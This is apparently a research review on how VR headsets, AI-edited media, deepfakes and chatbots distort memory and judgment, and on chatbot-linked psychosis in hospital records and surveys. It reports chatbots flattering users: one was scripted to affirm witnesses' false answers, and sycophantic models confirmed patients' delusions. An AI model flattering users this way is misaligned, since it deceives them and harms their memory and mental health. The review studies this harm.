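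The assumption behind the bias may also be wrong. In *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene*, Kunapuli, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 people in a cluttered office, who remembered virtual objects slightly better than physical ones. If people learn from experience that virtual things can be memorable, they may stop attributing their dim memories to the headset and lose the protection the bias gives them.

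### The chair

In all these tests, people answered questions about objects that an experimenter had told them to look at for a while. Wiesing, Comadran and Slater (2025), in *Confusing virtual reality with reality*, instead watched what people did. Their 49 participants put on a headset and, in a copy of a real room, met a virtual experimenter who invited them to sit on a chair. 20% sat down without checking that a real chair was there.

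About ten people put their weight on furniture they knew was virtual. Sitting down is better evidence of belief than a racing heart or a sudden flinch, because someone who sits on a chair that isn't there will fall.

A participant who sat down on the virtual chair may have known it was virtual but believed that a real one stood in the same place, since designers sometimes put a physical prop where a virtual object appears so that users have something to touch. Others may have trusted that a university laboratory would not put them at risk of falling, or sat down out of habit. Only those who mistook the virtual chair for a real one were confused about what is real, and they behaved the same way as everyone else who sat down.

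The risk of injury is the same too, and it would be greater at home, where nobody is standing by. Researchers could find out what sitters believe by stopping them at the last moment and asking what they expect to feel beneath them. Even with an experimenter inviting them to sit, 80% of people did not simply sit down, so most did not treat the chair as they would an ordinary one.

### The tablet in the drawer

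During the headset session, the virtual experimenter used a tablet computer to ask about motion sickness, then put it in a drawer. The XR Research Digest's *Research Roundup (#26)* (2025) reports that when participants came to the real room a week later and a real experimenter pretended not to know where the tablet was, 45% expected it to be in the drawer.

This might be source confusion. A participant may have remembered somebody putting a tablet in that drawer but forgotten that it happened in a headset. The real room would have made this mistake easier, because it had the same desk, walls and drawer as the virtual one and so reminded the participant of the event but not of the headset.

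But the answer could also be a reasonable inference. A participant may clearly remember that she saw the tablet in virtual reality. When she walks into the real room, the furniture is where the headset showed it, so the virtual copy seems reliable. If the experimenter can't find the tablet, it is sensible for her to suggest the drawer, because it is her only clue and a wrong suggestion would waste a few seconds at most.

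Her inference has a weak point. An accurate copy of a room shows where the drawers are, but the virtual experimenter put the tablet away only in the software. To expect the real tablet in the drawer, a participant must also assume that the program imitated what the laboratory staff normally do. Some participants may have assumed this, but others among the 45% may never have thought about it.

Some people would also have guessed the drawer without seeing the virtual room, because people often keep things in drawers. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of all visitors would guess the drawer anyway and another 20% would infer it from the virtual copy. That would leave only 10% who misremembered, less than a quarter of those who gave that answer. Under different assumptions, nearly everyone who gave it could have misremembered.

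To separate these groups, the experimenter could ask participants how they knew about the drawer. Somebody who replies "I saw it there in the headset" remembers where the information came from, while somebody who says "you put it there last week" does not. Researchers could also test whether fewer people suggest the drawer after learning that the virtual room was built from old photographs. That warning should change the answers of people who were making an inference, but it would do little to correct a false memory.

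The small sample also adds uncertainty. If all 49 people returned, the true rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 59%, and the rate for the chair between about 11% and 34%.

Wiesing and colleagues conclude that people may wrongly apply what they saw in virtual reality to real problems, which makes them vulnerable to deception. That conclusion holds on either interpretation. Suppose a seller removes a patch of damp from the ceiling in an otherwise accurate virtual copy of a flat. A woman who tours the copy may reasonably assume that the real ceiling is unstained too. Her belief is false, even though she knows exactly where she got it. A better memory wouldn't prevent this harm, because it comes from misplaced trust in the copy.

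### Attitudes after a virtual interview

The same experiment tested whether the virtual experimenter could influence opinions. Participants completed a measure of implicit attitudes to climate change before and after an interview in the headset. Such measures are designed to detect automatic associations, which people may not report when asked directly. Subtle differences in the wording of the interview questions affected participants' scores.

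This is evidence that the interviewer influenced people, but it is only weak evidence that they were confused about what was real. Leading questions can also affect people in ordinary interviews and on printed forms, so the effect doesn't require mistaking an artificial interviewer for a human. To attribute it to the headset, researchers would have to show that the same questions have less effect on paper. The finding does suggest that an interviewer's phrasing can influence people even when they know the interviewer is artificial.

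### Remembering a room and its altered copy

Cheymol and Lopes came closer to separating confusion from inference, because their participants saw the real room first. All 24 spent four minutes hunting for plastic balls in it. One group then played a virtual jigsaw game, while the other hunted for balls again in a virtual copy of the room. In this copy, the researchers had moved six objects, added six and changed the colour, shape or state of eight more. Participants did not know that a memory test would follow. Afterwards, they answered questions about the room's contents from outside it, and were clearly told to describe only the real room.

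People who had seen the virtual copy placed two of the six moved objects, a fire extinguisher and a cup, nearer to their virtual positions than the jigsaw group did. The other four showed no such shift. The copy did not reliably affect memory for colours, shapes or whether a box was open. It also did not reliably lead people to remember added objects as real, although five people who had seen the copy wrongly remembered a backpack, compared with one in the jigsaw group.

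With so many comparisons and such small groups, the two shifts could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports identical averages for the extinguisher and the cup, which looks like a copying error. And a participant who had forgotten where the real cup was may have given the virtual cup's location as a best guess. The weak results still matter because participants moved around and had a task, as headset users normally would. Cheymol and Lopes suggest that earlier experiments found more confusion over which objects were real because they made participants look at each object for a set time. If so, the rates of 17% to 27% may overestimate confusion in ordinary use.

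Even a rare memory error could be serious. During a fire, someone who often plays in a virtual copy of their own home could look for the extinguisher where it was in the virtual version.

### Children

Children may be more at risk because they have had less practice at working out where their memories came from. In 2009 Segovia and Bailenson tested this by randomly assigning 55 preschool and elementary school children to four conditions. Some children sat idle, some imagined an event that had never happened to them, such as swimming with whales, and the rest watched the event in virtual reality, performed by either another child or a virtual double of themselves. The researchers questioned each child beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

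Among the elementary school children, those who watched their virtual double formed significantly more false memories than those who sat idle, and so did those who only imagined the event. Virtual reality could therefore give a child a false memory, but the experiment provides no evidence that it did so more effectively than imagination. There are similar grounds to worry about an adult who keeps asking a child to picture something that never happened.

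The preschool children were equally likely to form false memories in all four conditions. The effect appeared only in the older children, although Cheymol and Lopes cite the experiment as showing it in preschoolers. The equal rates don't show that younger children are safe from the effect, because many of them may have formed false memories in every condition, leaving little room for a headset to raise the rate.

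With four conditions and two age groups, each combination had only about seven children, so one or two unusual children could have changed the result. The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than the evidence for an immediate effect. After a correction for unequal variation between the groups, the difference between the virtual double and idle conditions had a p-value of 0.03 in the immediate interview but 0.06 five days later.

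Later research with children has addressed other questions. For instance, in *The Impact of Fantasy on Young Children's Recall*, Dall'Olio, Amrein and colleagues (2024) used virtual reality to study how fantasy affects what young children remember. Researchers could repeat the 2009 experiment with today's headsets and several hundred children, and question them after months as well as days. They would need to tell the children and their parents afterwards which events never happened, and later check that the children still remembered the correction.

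## What AI-made pictures, video and explorable worlds do to memory and judgment

People who use a virtual-reality headset can later remember a simulated event as real. AI-made media can also change how people remember things they really saw. In experiments, healthy adults misremember photographs after seeing AI-edited versions, and misremember a robbery after a chatbot agrees with their mistakes. It is less clear whether AI causes more of these errors than a written sentence or an ordinary photo editor would, because few of the experiments compare them.

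### Edited photographs

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs of subjects such as politicians and holiday views. After two minutes of Pac-Man, participants saw a second set, which differed between four groups of 50. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw them with 12 of the 24 edited with AI, for instance to add a military vehicle or alter a woman's expression. The third group saw five-second AI-made videos based on the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos based on the edited ones. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

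| Second set | False memories | Out of 12 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 18.9% | 2.3 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 2.8 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 3.8 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 4.6 |

Editing the photographs clearly affected memory, but the evidence that animating the edited versions had a further effect is weaker. Animation did not reliably add false memories, although it reduced correct answers from 54% to 44%.

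The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image", so participants knew that the images might have been altered. The label did not fully protect them, perhaps because "enhanced" suggests brighter colours rather than an extra vehicle.

Some participants may have forgotten the original and guessed from the version they had just seen, rather than forming a false memory. But participants could answer "unsure", and the groups that saw edited pictures did so no more often than the others. Those groups were also more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

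The experiment had no group that saw pictures edited by a person. Participants saw only the finished picture, so a skilled human edit would probably have misled them just as well. With AI, people see such pictures more often. Phones now remove bystanders or combine the best parts of several shots with little effort from the owner, who may look at the result for years and never see the original again.

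### An agreeable interviewer

Unlike a photograph, a chatbot can respond to what a witness says. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and assigned them to four groups. The control group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

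One group answered the questions in an online form, another answered a chatbot that followed a script, and a third talked to a chatbot running on a language model. The researchers had instructed the third group's chatbot to agree with every answer and reinforce it. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were correct, added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail.

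On the five misleading points, the control group had false memories 10.8% of the time, the form group 21.6%, the scripted chatbot group 26.8% and the agreeable chatbot group 36.4%. The paper describes the last figure as a share of users, but it is a share of answers. The average person in the agreeable chatbot group had false memories on 1.8 of the five points.

The 25.6-point gap between the control group and the agreeable chatbot group can be roughly divided into three parts. The misleading questions account for 10.8 points, the increase seen when they were asked on a plain form. Asking the same questions in a chat window added 5.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's agreement added the remaining 9.6. A human detective who praised every answer might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

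A week later, the agreeable chatbot group's rate of false memories was about the same as before, at 36.8%. The control group's rate had nearly doubled to 20.4% as ordinary forgetting set in. The gap had shrunk to about 16 points, but the chatbot group remained more confident in its false memories.

This modestly supports the view that agreeable chatbots can mislead people of sound mind. The participants were ordinary adults, the conversation took less than 20 minutes, and the chatbot's agreement seems to have contributed to their errors. But those errors were about details of a stranger's robbery, which the participants had no reason to care about and no way to check.

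### Later experiments

Later experiments have had similar results, although none repeats the robbery study exactly. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 180 people read a news article and then did nothing more, read an honest or misleading AI-written summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026) that this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

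This is the most direct evidence that conversation has an effect beyond that of text alone. The reason could be the back-and-forth itself, or that people spend longer on a chat and see the false claim more than once. The effect on confidence differed from that in the robbery study. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of the things they remembered correctly, so the conversation may have made them doubt their memory in general.

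In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Watching body-camera footage or looking for errors largely prevented this. The 24-hour gap makes the experiment more realistic than most, but nothing in the design suggests that the same errors would have done less harm if an officer had written them.

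In most of these studies, the AI misled people because researchers set it up to do so. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) had 28 people use GPT to help them write a statement about a robbery video. It compared ordinary GPT with GPT given a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. People using ordinary GPT judged the intruder more harshly. Within that group, those who felt they had understood the event clearly were also more inclined to trust what GPT wrote. With so few participants and no group that wrote alone, the study can't show whether ordinary GPT made anyone's memory worse.

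People can also lose track of what they contributed to a piece of work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people solved problems with and without AI and were later asked, separately, who had come up with each idea and who had written the text. They made some mistakes about both. This is ordinary source confusion, and it matters for epistemic harm because someone who believes an idea was their own has less reason to ask whether the chatbot got it right.

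### Video against a sentence

A fake video may mislead no more people than a written description with the same content, which suggests that realism is not what distorts memory. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Face/Off* with 436 people and four film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Some participants read a short description, and others also watched a deepfake clip, in which AI had put the new actor's face on the original actor's body. On average, 49% claimed to remember the fake films, and the clip made no reliable difference for any of them. For *The Matrix*, 39% claimed to remember the remake after the deepfake and 45% after the text alone.

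Their paper also describes an older experiment in which researchers suggested to people that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. Of those who read a misleading account, 80% formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph of themselves in the balloon. In line with the source monitoring framework, Murphy and colleagues suggest that readers have to imagine the scene and fill it with their own details, which later feel like memories. A picture supplies those details, so viewers imagine less that they could later confuse with experience.

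This counts against the argument from vanishing cues, at least for false memories of events. But video sometimes has a stronger effect. In a 2010 experiment by Wade and colleagues, people who watched a doctored video of another participant cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as people who were only told that the video existed. They may have signed because they trusted the recording more than their own memory, which would be an error of judgment even if they formed no false memory.

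Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024. Only six compared deepfakes with another format, and their results conflicted. The two that measured memory found that deepfakes had no advantage over text. None of the 22 followed people beyond the session, so a "sleeper effect", in which people forget why they distrusted a message but remember what it claimed, remains possible.

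A newer experiment had similar results for belief. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, gave 982 Americans false stories as text alone, with AI-generated pictures, or with real video taken out of context. Only the real video was more credible than text, and only for one of the two topics, the war in Ukraine. Old footage with a false caption may therefore be enough to deceive people, without any AI.

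The percentages in these studies are not comparable, because the studies use "false memory" to mean different things. Murphy and colleagues counted people who said only that they had heard of a remake. Chan's team counted wrong answers about a car. It is harder to get people to claim that they remember a whole invented childhood event. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes work with repeated interviews and no AI, in which the share of people who made such claims rose from none at the first interview to about 25% at the third. Such figures may be too high. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports on a reanalysis of a well-known 2023 study in which 35% of people supposedly remembered getting lost in a shopping centre. The reanalysis found that none had a fully false memory, and that many had described real events or expressed strong doubts.

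### How well people spot AI-made media

People may also mistake a fake for the real thing. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on clips of everyday scenes, half filmed and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They chose "AI" and "human-made" almost equally often.

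On average, participants also had a realistic sense of their ability, expecting before they started to get 62% right. But they rated themselves about 13 percentile points better than other people. Those who were too certain about individual clips more often called them human-made and were more willing to share them. People who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be overconfident, so a person's belief that they can spot a fake is a poor guide to whether they can.

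Other results range from chance to fairly good:

| Study | Material | Real items recognised | AI items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature clips | 64% | 57% |
| *Can We Defend…?* | Video of crisis events | 72% | 60% |
| *Human Factors…* | Portraits | 86% | 85% |

In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people detected 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written prompt. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected three judgments on each of nearly 18,000 videos and let reviewers answer "uncertain". The portraits in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*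 (2026) gives the scores and finds that the newest AI models now do better than the people did.

Reviews report worse detection of AI-made media. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found nine studies of AI-made faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guess. In 17 of the 30 studies covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), researchers expressed no confidence that people could beat chance. Sarfraz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

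If generators leave fewer telltale cues as they improve, people should get worse at detecting their output. The low detection score for Veo 3 fits this prediction, but those clips differed from the others in method as well as quality. Scores from different studies can't show a trend, because each study used its own clips and researchers often pick the most convincing ones. The generators in these tests are also now about a year old or more.

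Participants in such a test know that some items are fake, but people scrolling through a feed may not consider the possibility. In one study in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. But people outside a laboratory can look for a clip's source or ask someone else. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where users do this together, and suggests that groups may still succeed where individuals fail.

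In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found that people judged images more credible when they had seen them before, whether the images were genuine or AI-made. A fake shared three times in a family chat may therefore gain credibility without any new evidence.

### Doubting what is genuine

People also mistake real footage for AI-generated video. When reviewers in the crisis-video study judged real videos, they answered "generated" 23% of the time. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* recognised only 48% of real nature footage as real. Across all the clips, half of which were AI-made, participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time, which doesn't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people generally lean towards assuming video is synthetic. The suspicion seems specific to landscapes, perhaps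 because they look too good to be true.

These errors don't show that AI-made media caused the doubt, since people might have misjudged some real footage anyway. Two experiments in the review by Ching and colleagues offer better evidence of an effect. Vaccari and Chadwick found that watching a deepfake promoted mistrust of news and social media. Ahmed and colleagues had people judge a news article about a public figure twice. Some of them saw a deepfake of that figure in between, which affected how they judged the genuine information. Both experiments measured the effect immediately, so it may not last. Twomey and colleagues instead examined Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine and found that the most common misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real media were fake, which is a useful claim for anyone who appears in an incriminating video.

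Telling people to be more suspicious may therefore not help. Suppose three viewers are equally good at telling AI-made clips from real ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.66, the average that Xue's team measured. The first has no bias toward either answer. The second has a threshold for saying "AI" that is one standard deviation lower than the first viewer's, and the third has one that is one standard deviation higher.

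| Viewer | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted | Correct if half are fake | Correct if a tenth are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Suspicious | 91% | 25% | 58% | 32% |
| Credulous | 25% | 91% | 58% | 84% |

When half of the clips are fake, suspicious and credulous viewers make the same number of mistakes. When most are real, the suspicious viewer is wrong about two-thirds of them. The credulous viewer makes the fewest mistakes in that case but still believes three fakes in four, which could be disastrous if one of them is a cloned voice asking for money. A warning improves overall accuracy only if it teaches people what to look for or makes them check. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes earlier research in which people who studied typical flaws in AI-made faces raised their accuracy from 48% to 59%, though newer generators may no longer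 make those mistakes.

### Worlds made to order

Generated worlds raise these problems in a space the user can walk through. They differ from an authored game such as Skyrim in three ways that could matter for memory. Skyrim's designers built one set of towns, so two players can compare what they saw, but a generated world may exist for only one person, with nobody else able to correct their memory of it. It also has no script, so the user can't learn what is supposed to happen next. Details also drift in Genie 4's worlds, so a door may not be where it was a moment ago.

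In Pyae's study of Marble, participants asked for personal scenes, such as a family Christmas, a concert stage, or a river and pagoda that mattered to them culturally. The worlds usually matched the theme but not the layout. One participant asked for a single table and three people on a sofa and did not reliably get them. Marble also added details nobody had requested.

The worlds did not feel very real. Presence averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the lowest rating, 3.3, was for whether the world felt like a stable place. One participant compared the environment to a film. However, Pyae had no comparison group using a human-designed world, and the picture sometimes lagged. People who found the system easier to use also felt more present, so better controls might raise the scores even if the worlds stayed the same.

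Pyae didn't measure derealization or test whether participants later confused their worlds with real places. The headset experiments are the closest evidence, and some of their results should apply to these worlds better than others.

Source confusion probably also occurs in AI-generated environments, since it doesn't depend on who built the virtual scene. As in the toy-animal experiment, the risk should be lower on a monitor than in a headset. Personal content could raise it. Someone who describes their grandmother's kitchen and then walks through Marble's version first imagines the room and then sees it with invented details, and both steps can distort memory. Writing the prompt may offer some protection, since the person might remember the effort of making the place.

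The findings on derealization apply less directly to generated worlds. Judging by the Skyrim trial, a generated world should have less effect on a laptop than in a headset, and Genie 4's time limit makes long exposure difficult for now. Drifting details might strengthen derealization, or they might remind users that the world is artificial.

AI-generated surfaces can affect how people treat real furniture. In Yu, Li and colleagues' *Chameleon* (2026), 42 people wearing headsets reached for virtual bubbles in a room of real objects. For some participants, AI had covered the objects in textures such as moss, bark or thorns to show how carefully to approach each one. They kept further away from the hazardous objects. Interviews showed that a person could know where a table was and still lack confidence in leaning on it. This is almost the reverse of sitting down on a virtual chair, and it suggests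 that generated scenery can also make people distrust solid things.

The result about the tablet in the drawer is the most likely to carry over to AI-generated worlds, because people can trust a mostly accurate copy too far without any failure of memory. A world generator that starts from Street View reproduces much of a street correctly and fills in the rest with invented detail, and a user planning a visit can't tell which parts are invented.

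## How often chatbot users develop delusions, and which users do

Someone who plans a visit using a partly invented copy of a street will discover the mistake on arrival, whereas a delusion would persist despite such evidence. Delusions are too rare to turn up often in experiments on a few hundred healthy adults, and no ethical researcher would try to cause one. The evidence on how often chatbot users have them therefore comes from medical records, surveys and chat logs, which are much less useful than experiments for determining whether the chatbot was the cause.

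### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's records and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The centre gave mental health care to 215,712 people between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The team classed 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

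A Russian news report describes the method in more detail. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, explains that the team searched for words connected with AI and kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. That left 73 people, whom the researchers sorted into three groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (chatbot use made symptoms worse) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
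| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The second and third groups served as comparisons. A man who believes that an AI is controlling him, but who isn't known to have used a chatbot, would belong in the second. The definition of the first group includes a judgment that the chatbot did harm, so the count of 28 can't be used as evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis.

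The researchers then assigned the chatbot one of four roles in each of the 28 cases, matching a scheme proposed by the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors. In 18 cases (64%), the chatbot was an amplifier, which worsened symptoms the patient already had. In six, it was the object of the delusion. In three, it was a catalyst that brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and in one it was a "co-author" that developed a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges.

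Most of these patients were in their first episode, and most already had symptoms for the chatbot to amplify. Both can be true because a first episode usually follows a period of milder signs, such as a growing suspicion that ordinary events have a hidden meaning. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If this is right, the people most at risk are those who are becoming ill and don't yet know it.

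The three catalyst cases matter most to the claim that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic. They make up 11% of the 28 cases, close to the tenth of cases in Scott Alexander's reader survey that involved apparent psychosis with no known risk factor. Neither figure is precise, and a doctor reading old notes can easily miss symptoms that nobody recorded. The Vanderbilt team's rating system also has not been clinically validated.

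### How firm the first-episode finding is

Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The difference from the neutral users is fairly convincing (p = 0.006), and the difference from patients who had delusions about AI without using it is less so (p = 0.03). If one of the 17 first-episode patients had had an earlier episode, the second p-value would have risen to about 0.06.

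Age could explain some of the difference. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and younger patients are more likely to be in a first episode regardless of what they do online. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that the early signs of schizophrenia and related disorders tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most.

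Clinicians may also ask more questions at a first episode because they want to know what changed in the patient's life, and worried parents may bring up the chatbot. A patient on a fifth admission already has a diagnosis, so a doctor has less reason to look for another explanation. First episodes could therefore be overrepresented among recorded cases even if chatbots were equally harmful to people who had been ill for years.

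People having a first psychotic episode may already have had psychiatric care. Лищук reports no significant differences among the three groups in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts. Men made up 68% of the AI psychosis group and about 64% of the other two groups combined, so the study gives little reason to think that men are especially at risk.

### What the notes leave out

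The search could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, the clinician wrote it down and the note contained one of the search terms. Many patients probably never mention it. In a RAND survey, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, most of them without telling anyone (Washington Times, 2026). People who become deluded and never seek treatment don't appear in hospital records.

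Some errors would raise the count instead. A doctor who has just read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for symptoms that would have worsened anyway. Bergson's team also searched for cases at a hospital where clinicians had already noticed an increase, and such hospitals may have more cases than most.

Torous told the Harvard Gazette (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026) that he had expected a wave of patients in Boston after reading the news, but he noticed no such increase. His experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt figures. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, so a psychiatrist could work there for years without seeing such a patient.

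The cases became more frequent during the study. Four dated from roughly the first 17 months, and 24 from the 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point out that this model was known for sycophancy. However, the number of chatbot users also grew, and clinicians had more reason to record the problem as they heard more about it. The patients used ChatGPT in just over half of the 28 cases, which makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to one OpenAI model.

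### Harm and help in Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already done a similar search of the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Two of the researchers independently read the matching notes and discussed any disagreements.

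The notes of 38 patients suggested that a chatbot might have done harm. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Every other category, including mania, had fewer than five patients. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

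These numbers can't show whether chatbots do patients more harm than good. A psychiatrist is more likely to record that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's paranoia than that it helped the patient write a shopping list. Although clinical notes omit most harms and benefits, they will therefore tend to exaggerate harm relative to benefit.

The notes probably miss a lot of chatbot use. In a group of patients with a median age of 27, only 126, or about 1 in 430, had notes that mentioned a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the public and of chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% had used chatbots for their mental health. Few such estimates exist for psychiatric patients, but it is hard to believe that only 1 in 430 of these patients had ever used a chatbot.

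Mentions of harm became more frequent during the study. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff and calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He accepts that the study doesn't establish a causal link, but thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

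The 11 patients with delusions amount to about 1 in 4,900, a somewhat higher rate than Vanderbilt's. The studies' different definitions may explain the gap. The Danish researchers counted cases as potentially harmful even if the chatbot was only the subject of the delusion, whereas Bergson's team put patients with delusions about AI in a separate group if their records showed no chatbot use. Adding that group would double Vanderbilt's total to 56, or about 1 in 3,900.

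### Young adults who are not patients

Surveys can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 952 people in the analysis, 846 had used generative AI. Of these users, 241 scored as being at elevated risk of psychosis on a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were.

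People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but they used it more often. About 22% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group, and they were more likely to start six or more conversations in a day. The paper's results show no reliable difference in session length, although its abstract suggests that they spent longer on chatbots. In the elevated-risk group, 46% said that AI served as a therapist for them, compared with 22% of the others.

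The survey also asked whether people agreed with 16 statements about AI that resemble common delusions. Here are four of them, slightly shortened:

| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| AI helps me understand secret messages meant only for me | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| I have discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
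| AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

People can agree with these statements without being deluded. Someone could agree with the last one as a political opinion about technology companies. Even the statement about secret messages had about 12% of all AI users in the survey agreeing with it, about 900 times the share of Vanderbilt's patients who had AI psychosis. Some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly, although Buck and Maheux removed people who failed either of two attention checks.

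The link with psychosis risk arises partly because the questions overlap. Someone who believes in secret messages will tend to score highly on a questionnaire about unusual experiences and also agree that AI helps with such messages. Careless respondents who agree with everything would strengthen the link further. The screening score placed more than a quarter of the sample at elevated risk, but only a clinician's examination can establish whether someone is at high risk.

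Still, the survey makes it less plausible that only a few dozen psychiatric patients have conversations with chatbots about delusional ideas. Because the low-risk group was much larger, it included 42 of the 100 people who agreed with the statement about secret messages, so the survey doesn't divide people neatly into the vulnerable and the safe.

### A woman with no earlier psychosis

Individual cases show how hard it can be to judge whether someone was previously healthy. *You're Not Crazy*, by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis or mania. She came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o.

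López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a woman who had worked on large language models and understood the technology better than most users. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she hoped that a chatbot might digitally resurrect him. It told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

She had also gone 36 hours without enough sleep. She was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, and *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* (Dolan, 2025) also lists depression, anxiety, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a family history of mental health problems. None of these had made her psychotic before, but lack of sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis.

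Under Vanderbilt's scheme, a researcher could reasonably call the chatbot a catalyst, because the patient had no history of psychosis. Another could call it an amplifier if they thought exhaustion and the stimulant had already started the episode. The choice would depend on whether her first strange idea came before or after she opened the chatbot, and medical notes seldom record that timing to the hour.

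A second case involved drugs from the start. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. Such reports can show how the factors combine, but not how often chatbot users develop delusions, because doctors tend to publish cases they find unusual.

### A week of conversations with Claude

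Chatbot companies have records of conversations, including those of users who never saw a doctor. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper lists Sharma and McCain under Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

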